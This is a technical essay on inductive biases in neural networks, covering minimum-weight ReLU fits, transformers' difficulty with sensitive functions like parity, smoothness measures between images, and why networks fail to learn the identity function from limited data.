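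The points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) are examples of the identity function. The identity fits them without any bend, but its slope gives it a penalty of 2. The single ReLU unit max(0, x) also fits them, with a penalty of only 1. The theorem implies that no function with a lower penalty fits, and that every solution with a penalty of 1 equals the identity between 0 and 2. Outside that range, the slope must fall below 1 on at least one side, and the drops on the two sides must add up to exactly 1. A network that fits these points with the smallest possible weights therefore interpolates the identity correctly but extrapolates it wrongly, and more examples between 0 and 2 would not change this.

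Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, remove the problem by adding a direct linear connection from the input to the output and leaving its weight out of the penalty. The network can then have any constant slope without penalty. Only curvature is penalised, so the identity is the unique fit with the lowest penalty.

Even between data points, the function with the smallest penalty isn't always unique. Where a function bends the same way at several points in a row, a gradual curve can have the same total curvature as a series of corners. Savarese and colleagues trained two networks, with 20 and 100 hidden units, on the same ten points. The networks learned different functions, both with the minimum penalty of 4.35.

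The theorem allows unlimited width, but N data points never require more than N + 1 units. *A function space analysis of finite neural networks* (2020) derives a related bound for finite networks on a limited range of inputs. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) restates the result for inputs between −1 and 1, again with a penalty on slope as well as on changes in slope. Its theory also covers deeper networks. A more serious limitation is that the theorem describes the best solution to the penalised problem, which gradient descent is not generally guaranteed to find.

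The greatest limitation is that the network has only one input. With two inputs, a ReLU unit creases the function along an entire line, and with three inputs along an entire plane, so it cannot bend the function in one place and leave it alone elsewhere. Ongie and colleagues handle multiple inputs with the Radon transform, the mathematics behind CT scans, which records the total of a function over every line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent. With d inputs, the size of the weights needed to represent a function is given roughly by the size of the (d + 1)th derivative of these totals as the line or plane slides sideways. With one input, this is the second derivative of the function.

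The requirements become severe as the number of inputs, d, grows. Ongie and colleagues guarantee that a network with one hidden layer can represent a function with weights of finite total size if the function's derivatives up to order d + 1 all have a finite total size. For an image of 784 pixels, that means 785 orders of derivatives. With two inputs, the natural counterpart of the tent shape in the drawing is a pyramid that rises from a flat plane. A network with one hidden layer would need weights of infinite total size to represent this pyramid, but a network with two hidden layers can compute it with small weights. So once there are two inputs, minimising the weights is no longer the same as minimising bending, and which functions can be represented with small weights depends on the network's depth.

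Ongie and colleagues also showed that no kernel has a norm equal to this cost. The derivation of spectral bias treats a network as a kernel method by assuming its weights barely move, so the two theories describe different kinds of training. They can also predict different functions for the same data. In one example from Basri and colleagues, a deep network trained without data over part of the range filled the gap with a slow wave. A more direct curve would have been fairly smooth but contained some high frequencies.

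### Transformers and sensitive functions

On strings of bits, the corresponding preference is for functions with low sensitivity. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* provided experimental evidence for this preference in transformers, which in practice fail to learn parity on long inputs. The difficulty must lie in training. An earlier theoretical result seemed to explain it by showing that two simplified models of a transformer cannot compute parity for every input length, but more realistic models can.

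Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attributed the difficulty of learning parity to the shape of the loss. In a transformer, each position collects information from the others through attention, which takes a weighted average. If the average covers N bits about equally, flipping one of them changes it by only about 1/N. Parity changes whenever one bit flips, so later steps must amplify these tiny changes. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a list of numbers by their spread, which amplifies differences greatly when the spread is close to zero. But it also amplifies the effect of small errors in the weights. A transformer that computes parity is therefore at a sharp minimum of the loss, where a slight change to the weights ruins the answer, and gradient descent is unlikely to find such a point or stay there.

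Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer fitting a highly sensitive function must be at a steep minimum, and tested this by training transformers on inputs of increasing length. As the inputs got longer, the loss became steeper around the solutions for parity, but its steepness did not change significantly for majority, whose average sensitivity grows much more slowly.

Kövér and colleagues isolated the role of layer normalisation. Practical implementations add a small number to the spread to avoid dividing by zero, which also limits how much layer normalisation can amplify its input. They proved that, with this addition, a transformer cannot compute any non-constant function of bits with a fixed margin at every input length. They also measured the sensitivity of transformers with random weights. Most inputs had sensitivities close to zero, and this tendency persisted after training.

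The difficulty arises only when the transformer answers in one pass. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) explains that the minima become much less sharp when the transformer writes out intermediate steps. For parity, after each bit it can write down whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Each step then depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input, regardless of the string's length. The paper also identifies multiplication and finding a median as tasks whose sensitivity grows in proportion to input length.

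A preference for low sensitivity can also lead to the wrong function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies training data in which some input bits are wrong but the answers were computed from the correct bits. The best guess from the noisy bits is often a less sensitive function than the true rule, because noise makes fine distinctions between inputs unreliable. Transformers recovered several commonly studied rules despite the noise. But for random functions on enough bits, the best guess is on average less sensitive than the true rule, and a learner that favours low sensitivity will typically fail to find the rule even where the data are in principle sufficient to identify it.

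### Smoothness between real images

The theorems and controlled experiments cover small or idealised cases. To measure ordinary image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues used their effective degree. On the line between two inputs x₁ and x₂, they evaluate the network at αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂ for many values of α between 0 and 1, and fit the outputs with a sum of Chebyshev polynomials:

c₀T₀(u) + c₁T₁(u) + … + c_K T_K(u), with u = 2α − 1.

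Here T₀ = 1, T₁ = u, and each later polynomial follows from T_{k+1} = 2uT_k − T_{k−1}. The effective degree is Σ k|c_k|, averaged over many pairs of inputs. A normalised version divides by Σ|c_k|.

An output that rises steadily from 0 to 1 equals ½T₀ + ½T₁, so its effective degree is ½. One that starts at 0, rises to 1 halfway and returns to 0 along a parabola equals ½T₀ − ½T₂, so its effective degree is 1. A constant output has effective degree 0. A steady slope therefore adds to effective degree, though less than bending does, but adds nothing to total curvature.

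Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18, a widely used convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 in 27 configurations, combining three batch sizes, three learning rates and three strengths of penalty on the weights. They averaged each configuration over three runs. The correlation between effective degree and the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy, was 0.94. Two measures of sharpness predicted the gap less well. Among these networks, those with larger weights overall tended to have smaller gaps, which is hard to reconcile with using small weights as a general stand-in for simplicity.

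The figure of 0.94 makes effective degree look slightly better than it should, because the researchers report the better of its two versions, although they gave the sharpness measures a similar choice of settings. The figure also comes from one architecture and one data set, and it concerns the gap rather than accuracy. A network that gives the same answer for every image has an effective degree of zero and no gap, but it is right on only a tenth of CIFAR-10 images.

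A second test used grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. The test trained a two-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the cases of division modulo 97. Effective degree rose while the network memorised, peaked near the point where the error on new cases dropped, and then fell. The size of the weights rose throughout, and the sharpness measures either fell early or fluctuated. Of the measures compared, only effective degree changed direction when the network began to generalise.

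To go beyond correlation, Zhang and colleagues added effective degree to the loss as a penalty. This raised a small vision transformer's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.8 to 90.8 per cent. Penalising the network's first derivatives at the training images, which amounts to penalising gradient energy, left accuracy at 87.8 per cent. When they computed the effective degree penalty between images of random pixels instead, accuracy was 87.3 per cent. These comparisons suggest that smoothness between real images helps, and that smoothness at the images themselves or far away from them is not a substitute.

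The penalty did not help when the simplest feature was the wrong one to use. The researchers joined pictures of the digits 0 and 1 to photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half was enough to identify the class. With or without the penalty, the network relied almost entirely on the digit. When they randomised the digits, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 48 per cent, no better than guessing.

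### Fine detail in images

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) applies the idea of frequency to the images instead of the function. Low frequencies in an image are gradual changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies are fine detail. The researchers studied versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They split each image into low, middle and high frequencies, blended one band of an image into the same band of another, leaving the rest unchanged, and added up the changes in the model's output. They then divided this total by the distance between the two images in that band to get the model's sensitivity to the band. Their measure of simplicity is the sensitivity to low frequencies divided by the sensitivity to high ones.

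They then varied the smoothness of two convolutional versions by replacing each ReLU with a function whose corner is more rounded at lower values of a number β. At β = 1, the function is an ordinary ReLU. The table shows the results for the smaller version, ResNet-50, after further training on CIFAR-10. "Ordinary accuracy" is the average accuracy over CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets collected in a similar way. "Under attack" is the accuracy when an algorithm changes each pixel slightly to cause mistakes.

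| β | Low-to-high sensitivity ratio | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 90.7% | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 91.0% | 40.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 91.8% | 28.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 92.1% | 26.6% |

An older measure, based on the total change in output between two images, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32 throughout. It could not detect the difference because low frequencies dominate the model's response.

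Models that responded less to fine detail did better on ordinary images and worse under attack. This complicates any simple account of smoothness, because resisting small changes to the input is also a form of smoothness, measured in the worst case instead of on average. The attack algorithm uses the network's gradients, and rounded units may give it better ones, so a stronger attack may explain part of the drop. Consistent with this, images altered to fool the smoother ResNet-50 also fooled the larger ResNet-101 slightly more often.

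The best amount of smoothing also varied with the task. On photographs from wildlife cameras, where small details matter more, both convolutional models did best at β = 0.9, compared with 0.7 on the CIFAR-10 tests. A vision transformer, whose ratio was already 3.18 before adjustment, did best on the wildlife photographs when Chang and colleagues made it slightly less smooth.

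## What happens when networks are trained to copy their input

Several researchers have trained networks to copy their input, the first long before Skalse's remark. The networks fail in three situations that look alike. In one, some bit has the same value in every training example. In another, every input varies during training, but only in certain combinations with the others. In the third, a number is larger or smaller than any in the training set. These failures have different causes, and a network that avoids one can still exhibit another.

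### A bit that never changes

Marcus (1998) argued in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* that the networks psychologists were using as models of the mind do not extend rules to new cases as people do. He trained a fully connected network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs to return strings of 10 bits unchanged. It readily learned all 1,024 strings when trained on the full set. He then trained it only on the strings for even numbers, which end in 0. Given ten 1s, it returned nine 1s and a 0. Changing the step size, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples did not help.

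In what he describes as informal testing, Marcus also showed adults a five-bit version of the training set and asked what 11111 should become. They consistently answered 11111, though he doesn't say how many people took part. The last output is never 1 in the training set, so always returning 0 there is a reasonable inference from the data, even if people don't make it, and Marcus doesn't call the network's answer a mistake.

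He traced the failure to the way gradient descent changes weights, and called the cause training independence. The change in the weight from input i to unit j is proportional to

δⱼ xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the value of the input and δⱼ is an error signal for the unit. If xᵢ is 0 in every example, the weight never changes and keeps its random starting value. The outputs are also independent of one another, because the weights leading directly into an output change only in response to that output's own error. Nine outputs that have learned to copy therefore do not teach the tenth to do so.

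The unchanged weight is only part of the explanation. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) describes a later experiment with a network that had four input bits and a fifth input that selected between copying and inverting them. Marcus trained the network to invert all 16 strings, which exposed it to both values of every bit, and then to copy even numbers only. It still could not copy 1111. Although it had learned to invert the last bit, it did not extend copying from the other three bits to that one.

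Skalse also claimed that networks trained on odd numbers fail on even ones. The last input is then always 1, so its weights do change. Marcus found that these networks learn only to keep the corresponding output at 1. A one-layer linear network, which has no activation function, shows how this can happen. It can produce the 1 with any w and b that add up to 1, where w is the weight from the last input and b is an added constant. Gradient descent changes w and b by equal amounts, so w − b stays the same. If b starts at 0 and w at a random value w₀, training ends with b = (1 − w₀)/2. This is the last output for every even number, and it rounds to the correct answer, 0, only if w₀ was positive. The network therefore gets the last bit right for about half of random starting weights.

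In Skalse's other example, where a network is trained on one range of numbers and tested outside it, the result depends on the range. Written with five bits, the numbers from 0 to 15 all begin with 0, so a network trained on them has Marcus's problem with the first bit. In the numbers from 5 to 20, every bit takes both values, in enough combinations to determine all the weights of a one-layer linear network. If such a network copies these 16 numbers exactly, it must also copy the other 16. So for numbers written in binary, distance from the training range does not cause the failure.

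Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, repeated Marcus's task with networks that had only five inputs, five outputs and no hidden units. They trained on the 16 even numbers below 32 and tested on the 16 odd ones. One network was fully connected, and the other was convolutional, with the same few weights applied at every position. They trained each for 1,000 epochs from 100 random starts, and counted an answer as correct only if all five bits were right after rounding. Both networks scored 100 per cent on the training set. On the odd numbers, the fully connected network averaged 12 per cent and the convolutional one 100 per cent.

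The 12 per cent is probably luck. For an odd number, the last output of the fully connected network depends on a random weight that training never changed, and this is sometimes large enough to round to 1. The convolutional network uses the same weight to copy all five bits, so it learns to copy the last one by training on the other four. It does better because it has fewer ways to fit the even numbers, even though the fully connected network can compute everything it can.

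Mitchell and Bowers also question whether the comparison with people is fair. People can see that the same two digits appear in every position and that each output position corresponds to an input position. Neither fact is built into a fully connected network. To give people the same problem, an experimenter would have to use different symbols in each position and shuffle their order in the output, so that !h\*7@ might become 8j?:y. Someone who had never seen the counterpart of one of these symbols would have little basis for guessing it. Marcus's result therefore partly reflects what people know before they see the examples.

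The same problem arises with words if each word has its own input. Marcus trained a network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose", and it did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". In a related task, Mitchell and Bowers trained networks to tell sequences like "ga ti ga" from sequences like "ga ti ti", and tested them on words not in the training set. A fully connected first layer gave 45 per cent accuracy, about chance, while sharing weights across words gave 100 per cent. The test had only four sequences, though the researchers repeated it from 100 random starts. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) considers the general problem of recognising that two unfamiliar symbols are the same. Whether a learner can do this depends on the training procedure and on how the symbols are encoded.

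### A direction that never varies

A network can also fail when every input has taken every value during training. Suppose the training set for copying two bits contains only 00 and 11. Each bit has been both 0 and 1, but the two have never differed, so functions that fit the examples can still give different outputs for 01. On a plot with the two bits as coordinates, the examples lie along one diagonal and do not vary in the perpendicular direction.

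Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, studied an extreme case by training networks to copy a single image, a handwritten 7 of 28 by 28 pixels. For a one-layer linear network, they proved exactly what happens to every other image. Call the training image x̂ and the matrix of weights W. The gradient of the squared error is

(W − I) x̂ x̂ᵀ,

where I is the matrix that leaves every image unchanged. Multiplying this gradient by any image at right angles to x̂ gives zero, so no training step affects how the network treats such an image. If training starts from random weights W₀, the network ends up computing

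f(x) = x∥ + W₀ x⊥,

where x∥ is the part of x that lies along the training image and x⊥ is the rest. This is Theorem 1 of the paper. The network copies the first part exactly and passes the second through the random matrix with which it started.

Suppose images have two pixels and the training image is (1, 0). If turning on the second pixel alone gives the output (−0.2, 0.1) before training, then after training the input (3, 1) gives 3 × (1, 0) + (−0.2, 0.1) = (2.8, 0.1). This is Marcus's failure again, because the second pixel was always 0 in training. If the training image is (1, 1) instead, both pixels are on in training, but the random matrix still affects the output whenever the two pixels differ. An unseen bit is therefore a special case of an unseen direction, at least in a one-layer linear network.

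Images of 28 by 28 pixels can vary in 784 independent directions, and training on a single image of a 7 determines the network's output along only one of them. When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested the network on a blend of the 7 and another digit, it returned a mixture of the 7 and random noise. It returned noise for images that had little in common with the 7.

The experiments also tested networks with more layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. Shallow fully connected networks also returned noise for unfamiliar images, while deeper ones tended to return the 7 whatever the input. This tendency appeared in ReLU networks with only three hidden layers and in deep linear networks. Deep linear networks can compute the same functions as a one-layer network if no hidden layer is too narrow, so the tendency toward a constant output must come from how training works through several layers.

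Depth mattered more than the number of weights. A linear network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units has 3.2 million weights, and one with three hidden layers of 784 units has 2.5 million. The smaller, deeper network behaved less like the theorem's one-layer network. Drift toward a constant output is not by itself evidence against a preference for smooth functions, because a constant fits a single example perfectly and is smoother than the identity.

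The problem persisted with much more data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained three networks to copy 60,000 handwritten digits: a one-layer fully connected network, a ten-layer fully connected network and a 20-layer convolutional one. All three copied new digits and blends of two digits well. Only the convolutional network came reasonably close to copying images that did not resemble digits. A likely reason is that images can vary in many ways that even 60,000 digits do not cover. For example, the corners are black in practically all of the digits.

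A convolutional network can learn to copy from far less data, because one image contains many examples. A single layer with a 5-by-5 filter has only 25 weights for a greyscale image. Each of the image's 784 pixels supplies one example, with the patch around the pixel as the input and the pixel itself as the correct output. If 25 of these patches are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, they determine all the weights and the layer copies every image. Theorem 2 of the paper bounds the error when fewer patches are independent. Adding a blank border to the training image doesn't improve the bound, because blank patches don't increase the number of linearly independent patches.

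When trained to copy a single image of a 7, convolutional networks with up to five layers learned a fairly accurate identity function, apart from flaws near the borders. Deeper networks began to act as edge detectors, and a 20-layer network returned the 7 for every input.

The constant output is surprising because drawing a 7 in a fixed place requires information about position, and a convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere. That information can come only from the blank padding that the network adds around the image. When the researchers tested the 20-layer network on images of other sizes, they found signs that it built the digit inwards from the borders over its last several layers. The network had learned a complicated way to ignore its input, even though copying it would have been simpler. A network of the same depth did learn to copy when trained on 60,000 digits, so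 depth alone does not prevent a convolutional network from doing so.

Convolution also helped less when the filters were larger. In five-layer networks, the outputs became blurrier as the filters grew beyond 5 by 5, and when the filters were large enough to cover the whole image, the networks returned the 7. This fits Theorem 2, since the same image has to determine more weights when the filter is larger.

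### A number outside the training range

Networks can fail to copy even a single number, which has no unused bits or unseen directions. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to return numbers between −5 and 5. Each network had three hidden layers of eight units. They trained 100 networks for each of 15 activation functions and tested them on numbers between −20 and 20. The networks copied accurately inside the training range, but with every nonlinear activation function the error grew quickly above and below that range.

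The researchers also tested the networks on all whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. The table shows the average error for some of the activation functions. A network that always answered 0 would have an average error of about 500.

| Activation function | Shape | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh | S-shaped curve, flat at both ends | 493.65 |
| Sigmoid | S-shaped curve, flat at both ends | 493.15 |
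| ReLU | Flat, then a straight slope | 83.63 |
| Softplus | ReLU with a rounded corner | 37.60 |
| PReLU | Two straight slopes, one of them learned | 14.66 |
| None | Straight line | Less than 0.0001 |

The results for tanh and sigmoid are consistent with outputs that stop growing at about 6 or 7, just beyond the largest number in training. ReLU networks behave differently because the functions they compute are made of straight pieces. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that such a network extends its outermost piece indefinitely, whether or not the slope there is right. An average error of 84 corresponds to a slope that is off by about 17 per cent.

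This error is lower than small weights alone would give. By Savarese and colleagues' theorem, when a ReLU network copies the range from −5 to 5 with the smallest possible weights, its slopes on the two sides of that range add up to 1 instead of the 2 needed for exact copying. Its average error in this test would be about 248, three times what Trask and colleagues measured. However, the theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, and Trask and colleagues' networks had three.

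More examples from the same range would not solve the problem. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, put a limit on what such examples can reveal. Suppose that two functions differ by a typical amount ε within the training range, and that one has n examples with random noise of size σ. Whatever test one uses to choose between them, there is at least one of the two that it correctly identifies with probability no higher than

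Φ( √n ε / 2σ ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the difference is a hundredth of the noise, 100 examples give at most a 52 per cent chance, barely better than a coin flip. The identity and the smallest-weight network just described do not differ at all within the range, so ε is 0 and no number of examples helps.

A better choice of input can help. Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network on sin x between −π and π. Its error was 0.3 per cent inside this range but 156 per cent between π and 3π, where its output levelled off. When they gave an identical network the pair (sin x, cos x) as input instead of x, the error was 0.3 per cent in both ranges. The pair maps every x to a point on a circle, so inputs from the second range fall among the training inputs. The same pair would not work for the identity function, because x and x + 2π map to the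 same point but need different outputs.

Training on other data can also supply the missing assumption. TimesFM, a forecasting model trained on many time series, continued the sine wave with an error of 8.9 per cent from the plain numbers. But when Aguilar and colleagues gave it values from a polynomial that almost matches the sine between −π and π and diverges sharply outside that range, TimesFM wrongly predicted something close to a sine wave again.

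For the identity, the most direct remedy is to make the network linear. Marcus pointed out that if one linear unit represents the whole number, the network can compute only functions of the form mx + b. A few examples of copying then determine m and b, which apply to every number. Such a network cannot learn most other functions.

Trask and colleagues proposed the neural arithmetic logic unit, which has two parts. One adds and subtracts the inputs, using weights that the design steers towards −1, 0 or 1. The other multiplies and divides them by doing the same with their logarithms, and a learned gate chooses between the two. Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021), in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, report that the unit has trouble with negative numbers and division and does not always settle on the right weights. They describe several later designs that address these problems.

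Linearity solves only the problem of range. By Theorem 1, a one-layer linear network trained on a single image will perfectly copy a version of that image that is ten times as bright, but it will add noise to almost any other image. Weight sharing, which solved Marcus's task, doesn't help when the input is a single number, because there are no other positions to share weights with.

### A case from 2026

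These failures can be hard to tell apart. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested a small transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented in 2023 as a model of how people learn rules. Its input is a set of examples from an invented language, followed by a new phrase to interpret. Some words stand for coloured discs and others for rules, such as "repeat the previous disc three times". In training, every rule produced between two and eight discs.

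Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced the "three" in "three times" with other numbers. The transformer could apply the rule for two to eight repetitions, though less accurately for the higher numbers. It failed at nine repetitions and at one, which is the identity function. It failed outside this range even when the examples in its input included the answer and it only had to copy that answer.

The transformer seems to need separate training for each rule length, which resembles Marcus's unseen bit more than an unseen range. Lengths one and nine both lie outside the lengths in training, so trouble with extrapolation could explain the failures there. But Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new version without any rules of length four, and it could not reliably apply such a rule. A learner that had trouble only with extrapolation should have managed this, since the training included both shorter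 and longer rules.

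## Whether the identity function counts against smoothness

Skalse's remark about the identity function is a single sentence, and he drew no conclusion from it. Written out as an argument against smoothness, it might go like this:

1. A learner with a bias towards smooth functions will learn a smooth target.
2. The identity function is smooth.
3. Fully connected networks fail to learn the identity function.
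4. Therefore, fully connected networks do not have a bias towards smooth functions.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the experiments on copying seem to support the claim that networks fail. The argument is weakest in its claim that a smoothness bias would lead to success. Such a bias leads a learner to the smoothest function that fits its training data, which need not be the function that produced the data. The calculations below, which are original except where a source is named, show how much the two functions can differ.

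### A smooth target and the smoothest fit

Let R(f) be any measure of how rough a function is, such as gradient energy or total curvature. A learner with a perfect smoothness bias returns the function f̂ that has the lowest R of all those that fit the training data. The target f* also fits the data, so it is one of the candidates, and therefore

R(f̂) ≤ R(f*).

The smoothness of the target guarantees only that the learner's answer will be at least as smooth as the target. The answer can still be a different function. Aguilar and colleagues point out that infinitely many functions agree on any finite training range, to any desired accuracy, and differ arbitrarily outside it.

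No function can be smoother than a target with zero roughness, so a learner that prefers smooth functions is less likely to choose another function instead. If roughness is measured by gradient energy, only constant functions have zero roughness, and a learner that minimises gradient energy needs one example to learn a constant. If it is measured by total curvature, every straight line has zero roughness, and a learner that minimises curvature needs two examples to learn any of them, including the identity function on single numbers. But the identity function has a gradient energy of 1, so a learner that minimises gradient energy will learn it only if the data rule out every function with lower gradient energy.

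### The last bit of an even number

In Skalse's example, a network learns to copy binary numbers from even numbers only, so the last bit is 0 in every training example. Suppose that a single linear unit produces the last output. Across all the even numbers, the other bits vary while the correct answer stays the same, so training shrinks their weights to zero and the calculation can ignore them. Write the bit 0 as −1 and the bit 1 as +1, and let the unit return wx + b, where x is the last bit. Since x = −1 must give −1, every solution satisfies

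b − w = −1.

The table compares three of these solutions.

| Solution | w | b | Output when the last bit is +1 | Gradient energy, w² | Squared weights, w² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answer −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest weights | ½ | −½ | 0 | ¼ | ½ |

The constant function has the lowest gradient energy and the lowest average sensitivity, which is 0 compared with 1 for copying. By these measures, a learner with a perfect smoothness bias would get the last bit of every odd number wrong, as Marcus's networks did. The solution with the smallest weights is a compromise between the constant function and copying, and its output for the unseen bit is a tie.

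Gradient descent changes w and b by equal amounts in opposite directions here, so training doesn't change their sum, which is the output for the unseen bit. The result is therefore the tie if both start at zero, and random if they start at random values.

The result also depends on how the bits are encoded. With 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, w keeps its starting value, as in Marcus's networks, and that value becomes the output for the unseen bit. Starting from zero therefore gives the constant instead of a tie. With either encoding, the starting weights determine what a single linear unit does with the unseen bit, regardless of how smooth the candidates are.

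A second layer changes this. Let the output be a(wx + c) + b, again with −1 and +1 as the bits, and start from a = w = 0.01 and b = c = 0. A change in b changes the output by the same amount, but the effect of a change in w is multiplied by a, so b initially learns 100 times as fast as w. Solving the equations for very small training steps gives a final b of about −0.998 and an output of about −0.998 for the unseen bit, so the network has almost learned the constant function.

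Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied the general case of an input bit that stays fixed during training. They proved for two kinds of linear network that the bit's effect on the output approaches zero as the starting weights get smaller. One kind has at least two layers and gives each input its own chain of weights. The other is a two-layer fully connected network, and the proof for it requires a condition on the starting weights and a target that depends on at least one other bit. They conjectured that the result holds for deeper fully connected networks. When the result holds, the average squared error on the unseen inputs is four times the influence of the fixed bit. A copied bit has influence 1, so the error is 4, which is what a network gets by answering −1 when the right answer is +1.

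This is part of a wider pattern. Abbe and colleagues found that transformers tend to learn the fit whose polynomial has the least weight on long terms, with the longest terms compared first. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that such a fit never depends on a bit that stayed fixed in training, because replacing that bit with its training value shortens the terms that contain it without changing the fit to the training data. A learner of this kind therefore fails to learn any target that depends on a fixed bit, however smooth the target is.

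Nor is the identity the only smooth function that this affects. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among three voters, where the first two never both vote −1 in the training data. The fit with the least weight on long terms is

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃).

If the first two voters choose −1 and the third chooses +1, the majority is −1, but this formula gives +1. The fit with the lowest gradient energy over all eight possible combinations of votes gives +½ in the same case, which still has the wrong sign.

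### Copying vectors

The same calculation works for images, or any other vectors of d numbers. Suppose a linear map W copies n training examples, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. It must then copy every weighted sum of them. These sums make up the span of the examples, which has n dimensions. The examples don't constrain what W does in the remaining d − n directions at right angles to the span.

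The gradient energy of a linear map is the sum of its squared weights, as Dherin and colleagues note. It also equals the sum of the squared lengths of the map's outputs for d unit vectors at right angles to one another. If n of these vectors lie in the span, they contribute 1 each, and so

gradient energy of W = n + (contribution of the other d − n directions).

The gradient energy is lowest, at n, when W sends all the other directions to zero, which makes it the projection onto the span. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2018) identifies this projection as the solution that gradient descent reaches when all the weights start at zero. The identity function copies every direction, so its gradient energy is d.

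For example, suppose that images have two pixels and the only training image is (1, 1). The projection replaces both pixels with their average, so it turns (1, 0) into (½, ½). Its gradient energy is 1, compared with 2 for the identity. With one training image of 28 by 28 pixels, the projection's energy is still 1, but the identity's is 784. The two energies are equal only when the training set has 784 linearly independent images, in which case the projection is the identity. So among linear maps, the identity is the smoothest fit by gradient energy only when no other linear map fits the data. The Lipschitz constant is 1 for both maps, so it doesn't favor either.

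If the map can also add a constant, it only has to copy the differences between training examples, and the lowest gradient energy falls to n − 1. With a single training image, that minimum is zero, and the smoothest fit returns the image for every input. The deep fully connected networks of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues did the same, returning their training image, a 7, whatever the input.

Training does not change a one-layer network's random starting weights in directions that the training examples don't cover. If those weights have mean zero and variance 1/d, a common choice, each such direction adds 1 to the gradient energy on average. The average total is then n + (d − n) = d, the same as for the identity. With few examples, the Lipschitz constant is about 2, compared with 1 for the identity. The noise that these networks return for unfamiliar images is therefore not evidence of a smoothness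 bias.

Deeper networks may behave differently because of the function they compute before training. Dherin and colleagues found that ReLU networks with standard random weights begin close to the function that always returns zero, and that more layers bring them closer. Such a network can fit a single training image while staying nearly constant.

Nonlinear networks can also be limited to the span of their training examples. *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (2019) proves that a network with one nonlinear hidden layer can output only weighted sums of its training examples if its starting weights are built from those examples. Ordinary random weights do not meet this condition.

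### Copying a single number

The choice of measure matters more when the inputs and outputs are single numbers. Suppose the training examples are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Every measure in the table allows the identity between 0 and 2, but the measures give different results beyond 2. The gradient energy here is an average over a range that includes 10.

| What the learner minimises | Shape beyond the data | Output for 10 |
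|---|---|---|
| Gradient energy | Flat | 2 |
| Total curvature | Straight, with slope 1 | 10 |
| Lipschitz constant | Any slopes between −1 and 1 | Anything from −6 to 10 |
| Squared weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer | Straight, with slopes on the two sides that add up to 1 | Anything from 2 to 10 |

The last row follows from the theorem of Savarese and colleagues. Only the curvature penalty guarantees the right answer, so failure to copy numbers outside the training range would be evidence against a bias toward low curvature. The same failure is expected if the learner minimises gradient energy.

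Trask and colleagues found that the error networks make when copying numbers outside the training range depends on the activation function. Networks with S-shaped units failed consistently, while units made of two straight slopes, which learned to be nearly linear, reduced the error somewhat. S-shaped units level off whatever they learn, but units with two straight slopes need not, so the difference may be due more to the shape of the units than to any preference for smooth functions.

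The rest of the architecture also matters. *Exactness at Inference* says that errors grow without limit, but it makes this claim only for networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. It cites experiments in which the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs instead drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the single answer that would have done best on that data.

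### Whether networks really fail to learn the identity

Fully connected networks can learn the identity if the training data are varied enough. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved this for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and their result holds for any linear function. The training inputs must cover every direction from the origin, and with enough of them the network learns the function everywhere, including far outside the training range. In principle, 2d examples are enough for inputs with d dimensions, if they consist of d vectors at right angles to one another and the same vectors with their signs reversed. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, that is 1,568 examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used far more, 60,000 handwritten digits, but those images leave out many directions.

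Xu and colleagues also trained networks of various depths and widths on linear targets. The error outside the training range was small when the data covered all directions, and much larger when one input had the same value in every example, as it does with Skalse's even numbers.

*Exactness at Inference* separates two conditions for getting distant inputs right. The network must be able to represent the target, and the data must determine which of the functions it can represent is the right one. For example, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it won't learn all fifty from a training set that shows three. A network can represent the identity with only two ReLU units per input, but a training set of even numbers doesn't determine that the identity is the right function.

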